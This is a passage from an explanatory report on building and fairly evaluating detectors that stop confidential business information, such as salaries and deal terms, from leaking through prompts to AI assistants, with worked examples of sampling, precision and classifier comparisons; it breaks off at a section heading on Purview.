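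The second figure would be worse in an office where secrets are rarer than they were in the tests. Hart and colleagues were also classifying documents, which contain far more evidence than a dozen-word prompt.

### Leaked cables and invented card numbers

Alzhrani, Rudd and colleagues (2016), in *Automated Big Text Security Classification*, trained classifiers on American diplomatic cables from WikiLeaks. They criticized earlier studies, including Hart's, for testing only artificial "sensitive" documents built from public sources. This seems unfair to Hart and colleagues, who used real leaks. They also rightly objected that labeling a whole document as secret means labeling every paragraph in it as secret, even though many are harmless.

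Each paragraph in the cables has its own classification. Alzhrani and colleagues collected 74,121 paragraphs from four embassies, of which about 12.5% were Secret and the rest Confidential or Unclassified. They grouped paragraphs with similar wording and trained a separate classifier for each group. For example, in a group about oil contracts, the word "oil" appears at every level of secrecy, so the classifier has to use other features. This method beat a single classifier for all four embassies.

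Few companies have tens of thousands of labelled secrets, and bankers write differently from diplomats. The scores may also be too high, because Alzhrani and colleagues divided the paragraphs into training and test sets without regard to which cable they came from, so paragraphs from the same cable could end up in both sets.

At Facebook, Tanaka, Sapra and Laptev (2020), in *Scalable Data Classification for Security and Privacy*, found too few credit card and bank account numbers in the company's data warehouse to train a model, so they generated artificial ones instead. The model could then recognise types of data it had previously missed, and the team didn't have to keep a store of real card numbers. A program can produce a million valid card numbers because the format is public, but it can't produce merger memos this way because they have no set format.

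### How many examples are enough?

Many companies don't have enough examples to build a custom classifier in Purview, Microsoft's data protection suite. According to Microsoft's documentation, a person must select 50 to 500 examples that belong to the category and 150 to 1,500 that don't. A firm with ten merger memos could reach 50 by making lightly edited copies, but Microsoft's *Create a custom trainable classifier* advises that more diverse examples make a classifier more accurate, and near-copies add little diversity.

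The process creates a security risk because an administrator has to put the positive examples in a dedicated SharePoint folder, which gathers the company's most sensitive memos in one place. If the folder's permissions are too broad, the internal assistant might retrieve the memos. By default, only the person who created the classifier can train it or review its predictions. This limits how many people read the memos, but it also means one person decides what counts as confidential.

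Vajjala and Shimangaud (2025), in *Text Classification in the LLM Era*, used far fewer examples, fine-tuning a small model on just ten per category. Fine-tuning means further training a model that has already learned a language in general. Their method uses contrastive learning, which trains the model to produce similar numerical representations for texts in the same category and different ones for texts in different categories. Each text can be compared with many others, so ten confidential and ten harmless texts form 190 pairs, 90 within a category and 100 across categories.

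They compared this with GPT-4, which received the category names but no examples, on four tasks in eight languages. The small model was more than five percentage points better on two tasks, was about equal on a third, and did not help in judging the sentiment of tweets. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so a current model might do better without examples. The texts were also short and public, such as Bible verses and commands to voice assistants. Recognising that a command is about music is probably much easier than recognising that a price is still secret.

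### Turning a written description into training text

A company can often describe a secret that it won't hand over. Arunagiri, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Domain Agnostic Text Redaction from Natural Language Rules using Instruction Tuning*, convert such descriptions into training data:

1. A user describes what is sensitive, such as client names or contract terms.
2. A large model, Claude, expands the description into detailed rules.
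3. Claude applies the rules to sections of documents, removes the sensitive passages and explains each removal.
4. A much smaller model, Phi 3.5, learns from the rules, the passages and the explanations.

Users can later give the small model new rules without retraining it. Arunagiri and colleagues generated training data on revenue figures, client projects, audit results and internal methods, which is closer to confidential business information than most datasets. They report high precision on hand-labelled documents.

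If a company has no documents it can share, a model can write them, but it is hard to make them consistent with each other. In a real firm, a deal's code name appears in calendars, emails and invoices, and the dates agree. *Generating a Consistent Enterprise* describes a system that uses published statistics and the developers' experience to create an entire fictional company's data across dozens of business systems. One check tests whether a classifier can tell the data from a copy in which each column has been shuffled separately. If it can't, the columns aren't realistically related. For example, interns might earn as much as directors.

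Another model can then label the documents. *Can LLM Agents Sustain Long-Horizon Organizational Dynamics?* (2026) gives a model the role of data protection officer at a telecoms company and asks it to sort documents into a tree of sensitive categories. The model can propose a new category if no existing one fits.

*Security Document Classification with a Fine-Tuned Local Large Language Model* argues that sending documents to an outside service for classification creates the same exposure that DLP is meant to prevent. A company that uses a model to label training documents can avoid this exposure by running the model on its own computers or by sending out only invented documents.

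### How OpenAI built Privacy Filter

OpenAI's Privacy Filter combines several of these methods. OpenAI converted a small language model, originally trained to predict the next word, into a tagger that can label each word using the words on both sides of it. OpenAI trained the tagger on public data and synthetic examples. A model from the GPT-5 family labelled the public data that had no labels, using two prompt formats and two levels of reasoning.

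To make the synthetic examples, OpenAI varied the form of sensitive items, such as phone numbers, and inserted them into natural text. It used automated checks to discard examples that lacked the intended item, contained other sensitive items or were formatted incorrectly.

The model's "secret" category covers only API keys, passwords and other credentials, so it includes the password in the log prompt but not the Larkspur price limit. OpenAI's labelling rules exclude placeholders and example keys, and some of the training data was meant to teach the model to tell real credentials from fake ones in software. On a public collection of code files, the model found 96.5% of the tokens in real credentials, but about a quarter of the tokens it flagged were false positives.

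Privacy Filter also shows how quickly a trained model can adapt to a new policy. OpenAI fine-tuned it on different amounts of training data from SPY, a synthetic collection of legal questions and medical consultations, and then tested it on SPY.

| Share of training data used | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4% | 79.5% |
| 1% | 88.8% | 87.1% |
| 10% | 96.3% | 96.0% |
| 50% | 98.3% | 98.2% |

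Privacy Filter's precision started low partly because it also flagged details about other people, whereas SPY counts only information about the person asking the question. A small amount of data was enough to train it to follow the narrower rule, which is encouraging for a company with unusual rules. But the training and test texts came from the same synthetic collection, so the model might do much worse on real legal letters.

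OpenAI also has an internal version that distinguishes private information from public information of the same type, such as a home address from the address of an official state residence. A company would similarly need to distinguish a secret price limit from a published bid.

### What EnterprisePII contains

EnterprisePII, the test set that Patronus AI released in 2023, is closer to the Dana and Larkspur prompts. Patronus AI describes it as 3,000 annotated excerpts from business texts, including meeting notes, contracts, marketing emails and performance reviews. Its examples of confidential material include private company finances, customer accounts and HR data.

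A company could use Patronus AI's dataset to check whether a detector recognises business secrets at all. It is less suitable as the only training data, because the excerpts come from documents and don't resemble requests to an assistant, and the annotators couldn't know what a particular company had announced. The dataset is also freely available to developers, so a newer model may have trained on it, and a good score would then partly reflect memorisation.

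### Finding harmless text that looks secret

A classifier trained only on merger memos and lunch orders will learn to treat merger vocabulary as a sign of confidential information. To learn finer distinctions, it needs hard negatives, which are harmless examples that look sensitive. For starting a classifier with very few reviewed labels, Meta's *Privacy-Aware Infrastructure in the AI-Native Era* (2026) recommends choosing examples deliberately: rare sensitive categories, borderline cases, hard negatives, and items with conflicting evidence. Random sampling would turn up few of these. Meta's classifier sorts database fields, where "age" may describe a person or how long a computer has kept a temporary file.

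A company can find many hard negatives with an ordinary search engine. *Fine-tuning Small Language Models as Efficient Enterprise Search Relevance Labelers* (2026) describes a way to train a small model to judge search results. A large model writes queries based on documents, a keyword ranking method finds other documents that look relevant, and the large model grades each match to produce the training data. For leak detection, a company could use sentences from its merger memos as queries to search its press releases, training slides and routine reports. The results would share the memos' vocabulary, and most would be harmless.

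A search of the shared drive for harmless examples might turn up a forgotten memo about another confidential deal, and labelling it harmless would train the classifier to overlook similar memos. The company can have someone with clearance check the results, or it can use learning from positive and unlabelled data, a method that doesn't assume unlabelled files are harmless.

Suppose the drive contains 40 deal memos and the company has labelled ten of them. A model learns to distinguish the ten from everything else on the drive. Its score estimates the chance that a text has a label, and a text has a label only if it is a deal memo and somebody happened to find it:

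chance of a label = chance of being a deal memo × share of deal memos with labels

Here the share is 10 ÷ 40, or 0.25. The company doesn't know there are 40 memos, but it can estimate the share by keeping a few known memos out of training and averaging their scores. If the average is 0.25, a new file that scores 0.20 has a 0.20 ÷ 0.25 = 80% chance of being a deal memo, even though an ordinary threshold of 0.5 would exclude it.

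The calculation assumes that the labelled memos are a random sample of all the memos, which they probably aren't. The legal department might release only memos about completed deals, and those about abandoned deals may use different language. The estimate of 0.25 would also be rough, because so few memos are held back.

### Ten memos, worked through

Suppose a company has ten memos, each about a different past deal, and wants to detect prompts like the Larkspur one. For each deal, it could write or generate 20 confidential prompts and 20 harmless ones.

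The confidential prompts should vary in form as well as wording. One asks for a summary of the price limit, another pastes half a paragraph from the memo, and a third is a hurried question with typing errors and no company name. Some should disclose a different fact, such as which lender has agreed to finance the bid. The harmless prompts should be close relatives of these:

- a request to summarise the press release about the same deal
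- a question about how buyers usually set a price limit
- a student's exercise about an invented takeover
- a request for help buying a van for "£9,000 but no higher"

Some sentences are confidential only until the bid is public. If the same sentence appears in the training data labeled confidential in one example and harmless in another, the classifier can't classify both examples correctly. The company should either leave such sentences out or add the deal's status to each example. If it adds the status, the software must also supply it when checking a real prompt.

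The company now has 400 prompts in ten families of 40, one family per deal. It could train on six deals, use a seventh to set the threshold and test on the remaining three. The test set would have 60 confidential prompts and 60 harmless ones, all about deals that were not in the training data. A press release must stay in the same set as the memo about its deal.

A random split of the 400 prompts would measure something different, because nearly every test prompt would have closely related prompts in the training set. Suppose the company forgot to change the price limits, so that 45 of the 60 confidential test prompts contain a limit from one of the memos, and the classifier has learned only two clues, the exact limits that appeared in training and phrases such as "but no higher". These phrases appear in 30 of the 60 confidential prompts, 21 of which also contain a limit, and in six harmless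 prompts.

| How the company splits the prompts | Confidential prompts found | False alarms | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 45 + 30 − 21 = 54 of 60 | 6 of 60 | 90% | 90% |
| By deal | 30 of 60 | 6 of 60 | 50% | 83% |

The classifier has the same two kinds of clue in both rows. With a random split, the price limits in the test also appear in the training data, and they account for 24 of the classifier's 54 successes. The company's next deal will have a price limit that no existing memo contains, so 50% is the better forecast of how well the classifier will do on it.

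Putting a different invented figure in every prompt would remove this shortcut, but others would remain, such as a lawyer's favourite phrase or the name of a target's industry. Splitting by deal guards against shortcuts nobody has noticed.

Three test deals are still very few. If each deal had 20 confidential prompts and the classifier found 16, 10 and 4 of them, its recall would be 50% overall but would range from 20% to 80% across the deals. The company can get more from its memos by repeating the exercise ten times, testing on a different deal each time. It should also have people write some of the test prompts without using the generator.

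Published datasets can give a similar false impression of size. *LLM-Redactor* (2026) tests privacy filters on 1,300 synthetic samples, but they come from only 64 templates. The 500 samples of prose with personal data come from just 18 templates. This is enough to test whether a filter handles many different names, but it provides much weaker evidence that the filter handles many ways of writing.

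### Synthetic text may give itself away

*Synthetic Data Characterization via Training Dynamics* (2026) cites several studies that found that text from language models differs linguistically from human text and amplifies biases. If a company generates its confidential examples with a model and takes its harmless examples from real emails, the classifier may learn to recognise the model's style instead of confidential content. It would then miss a banker's rough note about a price limit and flag a harmless report that an employee had polished with an AI assistant.

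The survey *Synthetic Data Generation Using Large Language Models* (2025) warns that a classifier trained on clean synthetic text may perform poorly on text with typing errors and slang. Synthetic documents can also be too alike. In *Bayesian Low-Rank Posteriors for Scalable Membership Inference* (2026), which used artificial invoices to study what models memorise, real documents covered a much broader range than the synthetic ones.

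The simplest precaution is to have the same model write both the confidential and the harmless examples, so that its style no longer predicts the label. The survey also recommends mixing in real examples and varying the synthetic ones. Using several models may help. Vajjala and Shimangaud generated training text with three models, and classifiers trained on all three sources did better than those trained on one. But the combined set was three times as large, so the improvement may have come from quantity rather than variety. On three of their four tasks, classifiers trained only on this synthetic text matched or beat the smaller language models given no examples.

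Synthetic training data may do less harm than some people fear. Zhang and Pavlick (2025), in *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?*, found that it did not make a model rely more on misleading shortcuts when judging whether one sentence follows from another, although they had expected it to. They tested one fairly old model on a task unrelated to secrets, so a company still needs to test its own classifier on text that people wrote.

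### The classifier may memorise what it learns from

A classifier outputs a category and a score, so it can't reproduce a memo as a chatbot might, but its scores can still reveal information. In *Privacy Leakage in Text Classification*, Elmahdy, Inan and Sim (2022) planted phrases in a classifier's training data, then tried to recover missing words from those phrases using the likelihood the classifier assigned to the correct label. The method worked "to some extent".

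Suppose someone knows that a training memo contained the words "We would go to $__ a share for Larkspur". They could submit the sentence to the classifier 21 times, once with each whole-dollar price from $30 to $50. If the score is about 0.93 for most prices and 0.98 for $41, the limit is probably $41.

The risk varies between models. *Deconstructing Classifiers* (2023) notes early evidence that models trained to fill gaps in text, such as BERT, reveal less of their training data than models trained to predict the next word. It also cites experiments in which researchers extracted training data from a text classifier even though the data was irrelevant to the classifier's task.

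A company can reduce the risk before training by using old deals, whose price limits no longer matter, and replacing the names and figures. It shouldn't rely on a language model to make the replacements, because the model may copy a real number. An exact search for the original names and figures would catch most of these mistakes. After training, the company can hide the classifier's score from users and return only a decision to allow or block, which gives an attacker much less information. Elmahdy and colleagues suggest using their extraction method as an audit, so a company could also plant an invented price in the training data and check whether its own staff can recover it.

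### Reviewers disagree, and see only part of the traffic

Once a classifier is in use, reviewers can correct it. In Purview, they mark each prediction as correct, incorrect or uncertain. But reviewers who examine only flagged prompts will never correct the ones the classifier missed. In the earlier example of 10,000 weekly prompts, the detector left 9,712 unflagged, including ten that were confidential. A random sample of 200 unflagged prompts has only about a 19% chance of including any of the ten. Reviewers would probably find more of them by checking prompts that scored just below the threshold.

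They will also disagree with each other, as the people who annotated the *CI-Work* test did. Simple agreement makes the problem look smaller than it is, because most prompts are obviously harmless. Suppose two reviewers each judge 100 prompts and each marks ten as confidential, but they choose only five of the same prompts. They agree on 90 of the 100. If they had picked their ten at random, they would still have agreed on about 82. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, adjusts for this:

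kappa = (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) = 0.44

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. The reviewers' kappa was 0.44, so the classifier is learning from labels they often disagree on.

A stronger model can help settle the disputes, but it may be more reliable on some kinds than others. When OpenAI found errors in a public test set, it used a reasoning model to review items that Privacy Filter had flagged but the test set had not. The model marked about 10,000 of them as missing labels. People checked 100 of those decisions and agreed with every one, though that result is still compatible with an error rate of up to about 3%. For items that the test set had labelled but Privacy Filter had missed, people agreed with the model only 85% of the time, and OpenAI did not use those corrections.

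Meta labels examples by giving a separate, larger model three differently worded prompts and taking a majority vote. It sends cases to people when the three answers conflict or when missing a rare sensitive item would cause serious harm. It also keeps the model's labels separate from human-reviewed ones. In one case, a classifier seemed to improve when Meta scored it against the same model's earlier labels, but the human-reviewed labels showed that it had drifted away from the policy.

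If two reviewers disagree about whether a salary band is confidential, the company's policy is probably unclear. In that case, more labels won't resolve the disagreement, and someone has to decide what the policy means before the classifier can learn it.

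## How accurate are classifiers compared with pattern rules?

Classifiers outperform pattern rules in most published comparisons. The margin is wide on text with no fixed format and smaller on credentials. Most of those comparisons use synthetic text and contain few or no pay decisions or deal terms. A classifier can also find more secrets than a set of rules and still be unusable if nearly all of its warnings are false.

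### TorchSight against 48 pattern rules

The broadest comparison is in Ivan Dobrovolskyi's *Security Document Classification with a Fine-Tuned Local Large Language Model*. Dobrovolskyi, an independent researcher, built TorchSight, a free document scanner that runs on a company's own computers. It relies on Qwen 3.5, an open language model with 27 billion parameters, which Dobrovolskyi fine-tuned to sort documents into seven categories.

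The training set has 78,358 examples. Some come from public collections, such as software vulnerability reports, company filings and Enron emails. GPT-4 wrote almost 59% of the examples. About half of the set is ordinary synthetic text, and another 8% is synthetic hard cases, such as safe documents that look dangerous.

The main test used 1,000 synthetic documents. Dobrovolskyi gave the tuned model, the untuned base model and four commercial models the same instructions and up to 6,000 characters of each document. The commercial models were Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all from 2025. The pattern rules were 48 regular expressions for text such as cloud keys, card numbers and the first lines of private keys.

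The tuned model put 95.0% of documents in the right category, compared with 86.3% for its base model, 75.4% to 79.9% for the commercial models and 52.7% for the rules.

| Category (documents) | Pattern rules | Tuned model | Commercial models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credentials (150) | 84.0% | 96.0% | 99.3–100% |
| Personal data (150) | 52.0% | 100% | 87.3–90.0% |
| Financial (100) | 48.0% | 100% | 61.0–63.0% |
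| Medical (100) | 0% | 68.0% | 40.0–80.0% |
| Confidential (100) | 0% | 100% | 61.0–100% |
| Malicious, such as phishing (150) | 38.0% | 95.3% | 96.7–100% |
| Safe (250) | 87.2% | 98.0% | 36.8–77.6% |

The tuned model wrongly flagged 2.0% of safe documents, the rules flagged 12.8%, and the commercial models flagged between 22.4% (Claude Opus 4) and 63.2% (Gemini 2.5 Pro). A company that replaced these rules with one of those commercial models would have caught more sensitive documents but also interrupted more harmless work. The rules took 0.2 milliseconds per document, while the tuned model took 4.4 seconds.

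### What the 95% measures

A document counts as correct only if the model assigns it the right category. Labeling a bank statement as personal data is an error, although a DLP tool would stop the document under either label. The commercial models all scored between 61% and 63% on financial documents. Because the scores are so close, the models probably drew the category's boundary differently from the test's labels, rather than each overlooking the same third of the documents.

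The published precision and recall figures are detailed enough to work out where the tuned model's 50 errors went:

- It labelled 32 medical documents as personal data or confidential.
- It labelled six documents containing credentials as malicious.
- It labelled seven malicious documents as safe.
- It labelled five safe documents as malicious.

The tuned model flagged all 600 documents that contained sensitive information and never labeled a safe document confidential. Its 2.0% false-positive rate comes entirely from harmless documents that it labeled as attacks. Human reviewers don't agree perfectly on office text, so a perfect score probably means the test was too easy for a model trained on similar material. Dobrovolskyi created both the training set and the test set. He removed exact duplicates but acknowledges that the two sets may still overlap in style.

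The "confidential" category also covers very different information from the Dana and Larkspur prompts. Its subcategories include classified, military communications, intelligence and weapons systems, and its examples are "TOP SECRET" markings and military operation orders. The subcategory closest to business information is "internal". GPT-5 also scored 100% on this category, but it scored lower on subcategories because it invented its own. One of these was "confidential.mnpi", presumably short for material non-public information, the securities lawyers' term for facts like an unannounced takeover bid. The test counted this label as a mistake, although it is exactly the label a bank would want.

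The rules scored 0% on confidential documents, but none of the kinds of pattern that Dobrovolskyi lists is meant for confidential or medical text, so the rules had little chance of recognising either. A keyword rule for "TOP SECRET" would have caught any document with that marking. On the 800 documents in the other categories, the rules got 66% right and the tuned model 98%. This gap is a fairer estimate of what the classifier adds.

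A second test used 500 documents from public collections. The tuned model scored 93.8% and Claude Sonnet 4, the best commercial model, scored 86.4%. The test had no credential, financial or confidential category, and it did not score pattern rules. Five of its six sources had also supplied training examples, although the documents were different. The sixth was a set of medical transcriptions, on which the tuned model scored 82% and the other four models 100%. All 18 of its errors there were medical records that it labelled as personal data, so a DLP tool would still have flagged them. On the Enron emails, which most resemble office mail, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 87.5% and the tuned model 83.8%, a difference of three emails out of 80.

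Two reviewers then relabelled 200 documents from the two tests without seeing the original labels, and concluded that 15 of those labels were wrong. The tuned model's accuracy was 90.8% on the 195 documents left after they excluded ambiguous cases. That figure is inconsistent with the reviewers' error count, because they confirmed only ten errors by the model, which would make its accuracy about 95%. If 7.5% of labels are wrong, labelling errors could explain a lead of a few points over another model, but the lead over pattern rules is too large for that.

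The commercial models were also at a disadvantage because they received the label scheme only in their instructions, while the tuned model had learned it from tens of thousands of examples. Dobrovolskyi accepts that better instructions might have narrowed the gap. Newer models might narrow it too. The comparison therefore supports training a model for a fixed set of labels, but it can't show how well today's best models would do with a well-written policy.

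### How many warnings would be correct?

A low false-positive rate can still mean low precision when secrets are rare, as in the earlier example of 10,000 weekly prompts. The general formula is:

precision = (recall × share) ÷ (recall × share + false-positive rate × (1 − share))

Here "share" is the proportion of prompts that are confidential. Suppose staff send 10,000 prompts a day, 1% are confidential, and every detector has a recall of 95%. The false-positive rates come from the TorchSight test.

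| False-positive rate | Correct warnings | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0% (tuned model) | 95 | 198 | 32% |
| 22.4% (Claude Opus 4) | 95 | 2,218 | 4% |

If someone spends two minutes on each warning, the first detector creates about ten hours of work a day and the second about 77. The second would be useless as a source of alerts even though it finds the same 95 secrets. The Cloud Security Alliance says alert fatigue is already a problem with DLP, and staff who see 23 false alarms for every correct one will soon stop reading the warnings.

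Precision depends heavily on the share of prompts that are confidential. With the tuned model's rates, precision would be 84% in a team where one prompt in ten is confidential, but under 5% in a company where one in a thousand is. The deal team might therefore find a detector useful even if it raises too many false alarms for the rest of the company. But the deal team also writes more prompts that look confidential but aren't, so its false-positive rate would probably be higher than 2.0%.

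That rate is uncertain because it comes from only five errors on 250 safe documents. Its 95% confidence interval is about 0.9% to 4.6%, so precision in this example could be anywhere from 17% to just over 50%.

The calculation also shows that vendors' usage figures may include many false positives. The first detector flags 293 of 10,000 prompts, or 2.9%, close to the 2.6 sensitive instances per 100 prompts that Harmonic Security's 2025 data imply. Harmonic's detector may be much more precise, but a detector whose flags are wrong two times in three could produce a similar count.

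### Credentials and personal data

Pattern rules work best on credentials, but some rule sets are much better than others. *Boundary-Mutation Testing for Pattern-Based Secret Detection* (2026) ran three scanners on the same files, 400 with credentials and 700 without. Recall was 60% for TruffleHog, 80% for Gitleaks and 100% for GitHub Autopilot.

The paper warns against treating these results as a ranking, because small details of the test made a large difference. Gitleaks missed credentials followed by any of eight common characters. TruffleHog found none of the Amazon credentials when they appeared alone, but all of them when the matching secret key was also present. Someone who pastes one line of an error log is more likely to include the credential alone. The result of comparing a classifier with "pattern rules" could therefore depend on which scanner the study uses.

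Recall can be even lower outside a prepared test. *Secrets That Survive Everything* (2026) tested scanners on 194 credentials exposed in live web applications. TruffleHog found 71, a recall of 36.6%, although 89.9% of its warnings were correct. The best scanner in the study, SecretSifter, takes account of what the application does while running and found 77.8% with similar precision. So improving how a scanner collects text can raise recall as much as improving how it judges that text.

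A language model can also check the strings that pattern rules find. In *Secret Breach Detection in Source Code with Large Language Models* (2025), a fine-tuned model with 8 billion parameters sorted 3,000 such strings into real credentials and harmless text, with an F1 score of 0.985. (F1 combines precision and recall, and 1 is perfect.) The paper gives pattern rules a theoretical precision of 50% on this test, but only because exactly half of the strings were real. The test also doesn't measure how many credentials the rules missed, because it contains only strings they had already found. The result is good evidence for using a model to reduce false alarms after the rules have run.

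*Redacting Personal Data* (Yashwant, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) compared regular expressions with three designs that add a language-processing model, using 100 synthetic CVs containing 900 personal details. All four designs also had the name of each CV's owner. The regular expressions found 88.9% of the details, and the other three designs found all of them. None of the four removed any of the 600 business terms that were supposed to stay.

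All 100 of the regular expressions' misses were referees' names, such as "Greta Fontaine". Regular expressions can't recognise a name they weren't written to match, but they caught every phone number, address and date of birth. The other designs' perfect scores are weaker evidence than they seem, because the generator used only five referees' names. Yashwant and colleagues had also added a list of exceptions so that the model wouldn't mistake the "jack" in "pallet jack" for a person. A company with different vocabulary would need its own list.

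The extra accuracy added little delay. The fastest design that used a model took about 13 milliseconds per CV, while a typical request to an assistant took more than nine seconds.

Detectors score lower on larger and more varied tests. In *Model-agnostic PII detection with LLMs*, Dupuy and Gupta (2026) tested nine model-based detectors on 49,365 records from five public collections in eight languages. F1 scores ranged from 74.9% to 83.1%, and OpenAI's Privacy Filter scored 80.7%. Detectors got credit only for marking exactly the right characters. Dupuy and Gupta did not test pattern rules. They work at Amazon, which sells access to several of the models they tested.

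Their most useful result for business secrets concerns categories that the detectors' standard instructions left out, such as job titles and company names. Adding definitions and a few examples to the instructions raised one model's F1 on these categories from 12.1% to 73.3%, without any training. A detector can't be expected to find categories it was never given, so a comparison that leaves out the company's own definitions mainly measures the effect of omitting them.

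### Business prompts

The closest published test for this kind of leak is *PolicyGuard* (Park, Kim and Shim, 2026), by researchers at Amazon Web Services and OpenAI. Their detector uses a language model with a 106-line written policy to decide whether to allow a prompt, block it or send it for review. On 927 synthetic prompts for coding assistants, it stopped 96.5% of the sensitive ones and wrongly blocked 3.0% of the harmless ones, usually in under a second.

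Accuracy depended heavily on the policy. With only a one-line instruction to classify prompts, the same model stopped 60.1% of sensitive prompts. Accuracy also varied by model. With the full policy, Claude Haiku 4.5 stopped 86.4% of sensitive prompts with 1.8% false positives, while Llama 3.1 8B stopped 64.1% with 14.7% false positives. The range in the paper's abstract, 86.4% to 96.5% across four models, excludes Llama.

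Park and colleagues also tested the same policy written in JSON, a structured data format. It stopped 92.7% of sensitive prompts, with a false-positive rate of 1.3%. They consider this version weaker because its overall accuracy was lower. But about 40% of their test prompts were sensitive, probably a much larger share than in real traffic. If a company had 10,000 prompts a day and 1% were confidential, the JSON version would miss about four more confidential prompts than the plain-language version but raise 168 fewer false alarms. Its precision would be 42%, compared with 25% for the plain-language version. Many companies would prefer it, although the difference in false alarms is based on small counts in the tests, 17 for the plain-language version and about seven for the JSON version.

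The study doesn't include pattern rules, so it can't show how much the language model adds. Rules might have done fairly well on its business prompts, because Park and colleagues define confidential business information as material "marked with restriction indicators", and a keyword list can find a marking such as "internal only". The Larkspur prompt has no such marking. The detector missed 13 sensitive prompts, four of which contained unmarked business information, and the paper doesn't report how many prompts of that kind the detector caught. Seven of the 17 false alarms were questions about procedures, such as how to replace API keys. These questions are hard negatives for the log prompt.

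The one test that compares both methods on business prompts favours the rules. In *SafeGPT*, pattern rules found as many of the 22 unsafe prompts as the full system and raised fewer false alarms. However, the rules' false-positive rate varies widely. *SafeGPT* cites a rate above 40% for rule-based DLP in its introduction, but reports 0% on personal data and 50% on business prompts in its own tests. With so few prompts, the comparison is only a reason to doubt that classifiers are always more accurate.

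Davis hypothesizes that both large and small language models can classify sensitive data well in the files that employees upload to chatbots. The abstract gives no results. The payments company in *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* reports that its detector's accuracy varies by type of data, but gives no accuracy rates.

### What a fair test would contain

A company could compare the accuracy of classifiers and pattern rules by testing both on its own prompts. The prompts would have to stay inside the company, but it could publish the error rates.

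A company could measure false alarms and missed secrets separately. To measure false alarms, it would run the classifier and the pattern rules silently on a random sample of real prompts and have reviewers check everything that either one flagged. Real prompts contain too few secrets to measure recall well, so employees who handle pay and deals would write confidential test prompts about past cases. Results for credentials, pay and deal terms should be reported separately, because a fair overall score could include good results on passwords and a complete failure on deal terms.

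The sample of harmless prompts needs to be large. If a detector raises no false alarms on a random sample of *n* harmless prompts, its actual false-positive rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ *n*, at 95% confidence. Even with no false alarms, TorchSight's test on 250 safe documents could not have shown that its rate was below 1.2%. In the example of 10,000 prompts, the rate has to be below about 1% before most warnings are correct. Showing a rate below 0.1% would take about 3,000 harmless prompts with no false alarms.

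Classifiers should be scored separately on hard negatives, which are negative examples that closely resemble positives. *Corporate-Family Resolution Is Not a String-Matching Problem* (2026) shows why in a different task, deciding whether two company names belong to the same corporate group. Five methods had no false positives on randomly chosen pairs of unrelated companies, but had false-positive rates of 1.0% to 6.5% on unrelated companies with similar names.

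One way to include hard negatives is to pair each secret with a similar but harmless text and give credit only if the detector flags the secret and allows the harmless text. A keyword rule for "Larkspur" catches every prompt that names the company, but it gets no credit for the Larkspur pair because it also flags the news item. A detector that flags everything gets no credit for any pair.

A fair comparison would prepare both methods equally well. The administrator writing the rules should have the same example prompts and as much time as the person writing the model's policy, and should be free to use deal code names, exact matching and fingerprints. The model should receive the company's definitions and its record of what it has announced. Neither TorchSight's 48 general patterns nor the unadjusted instructions for its commercial rivals had this much preparation.

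The company should also test the two methods together. TorchSight normally runs its patterns alongside the model, but Dobrovolskyi turned them off when comparing models. A buyer who already has rules needs to know how many more secrets a classifier finds and how many more false alarms it raises. To compare detectors fairly, the company can set each one to produce the same number of warnings, say 100 a day if staff can handle that many, and then count the secrets among them.

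Nobody should adjust a detector after seeing the final test. Park and colleagues set a good example by keeping prompts from the same template together when they divided the data, then fixing the policy before running the test once. Their detector also made no errors on a separate set of 217 hidden prompts. If those prompts had been as hard as the main test and independent of each other, the chance of a perfect score would have been about one in a thousand. They were probably easier, or came from too few templates, so splitting by template doesn't guarantee a representative test.

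In *Chasing Shadows*, Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2025) measured how much such mistakes can change results. When they let 20% of the test data leak into a model's training data, its F1 score rose by 0.08 to 0.11, about as much as the 8.7-point accuracy gap between TorchSight's tuned model and its base. The researchers also reviewed 72 papers on language models and security and found at least one of nine common flaws in each.

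Another of those flaws is failing to record exactly which model a study used. Evertz and colleagues found that a model's precision and recall can change with its version and degree of compression. TorchSight's three versions, which differ only in compression, scored 95.0%, 93.2% and 93.0%, and the headline figure is the highest of these. A company that tests one version of a commercial model should repeat the test when the provider replaces it, because the false-positive rate it measured was for the old version.

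## Can an internal assistant be kept from telling the wrong colleague?

Anyone could reasonably ask an internal assistant, "What would I earn at band 7?" Whether the answer leaks a secret depends on which files the assistant finds and who is asking.

### How a permitted search finds Dana's salary

An internal assistant such as Microsoft 365 Copilot answers a question in three steps:

1. It searches the files and messages that the person asking has permission to open.
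2. It passes the most relevant passages to the language model along with the question, which Microsoft calls grounding.
3. The model writes a reply based on those passages, usually with citations to the files.

Suppose an HR analyst saves a spreadsheet of band 7 salaries and shares it through a link that anyone in the company can open. Months later, one of Dana's colleagues asks the assistant what they would earn at band 7. The search finds the spreadsheet because it mentions band 7, the permission check succeeds, and the reply gives Dana's salary of 182k as an example. The software worked as designed, but the analyst had shared the file too widely.

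Microsoft accepts that generative AI increases the risk from oversharing, though its staff wrote in a post about a training session that "AI doesn't create new risk—it exposes existing oversharing". They are right about the cause, but the risk is new for Dana because, as Bargury explained, the assistant does searches that colleagues would never have bothered to do.

### Four places to intervene

| Where the company acts | Effect on the salary spreadsheet | Main weakness |
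|---|---|---|
| Permissions | The colleague can neither open the file nor get answers from it | Somebody has to find the badly shared file first |
| Exclusion of labelled files | The assistant doesn't read the file, but the colleague can still open it | The file needs the right label |
| Check on the answer | A detector blocks the reply if it recognises Dana's pay | The detector needs to know who may see it |
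| The model's own discretion | The model may leave the figure out | It may also reveal the figure, or withhold it from HR |

Of these measures, only fixing permissions also stops the colleague from opening the spreadsheet directly. Microsoft lets administrators restrict a SharePoint site to one group, which overrides earlier permissions and shared links. Restricting a payroll site this way would have cancelled the analyst's link without anyone having to find it.

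When many people need to read a file, a company can encrypt it so that staff can read it without Copilot being able to process it for them. Copilot can summarise an encrypted file only if the user has the right to extract its contents as well as view it, so the company can grant staff only the right to view.

Even correct file permissions can't prevent a leak when the person asking is allowed to see the information but the eventual reader is not. For example, Dana's manager, who has access to the salary file, might ask Copilot to draft a message to the team about Dana's promotion. If the draft includes the salary and the manager sends it without reading closely, the team learns what Dana earns.

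### What Purview blocks in Copilot

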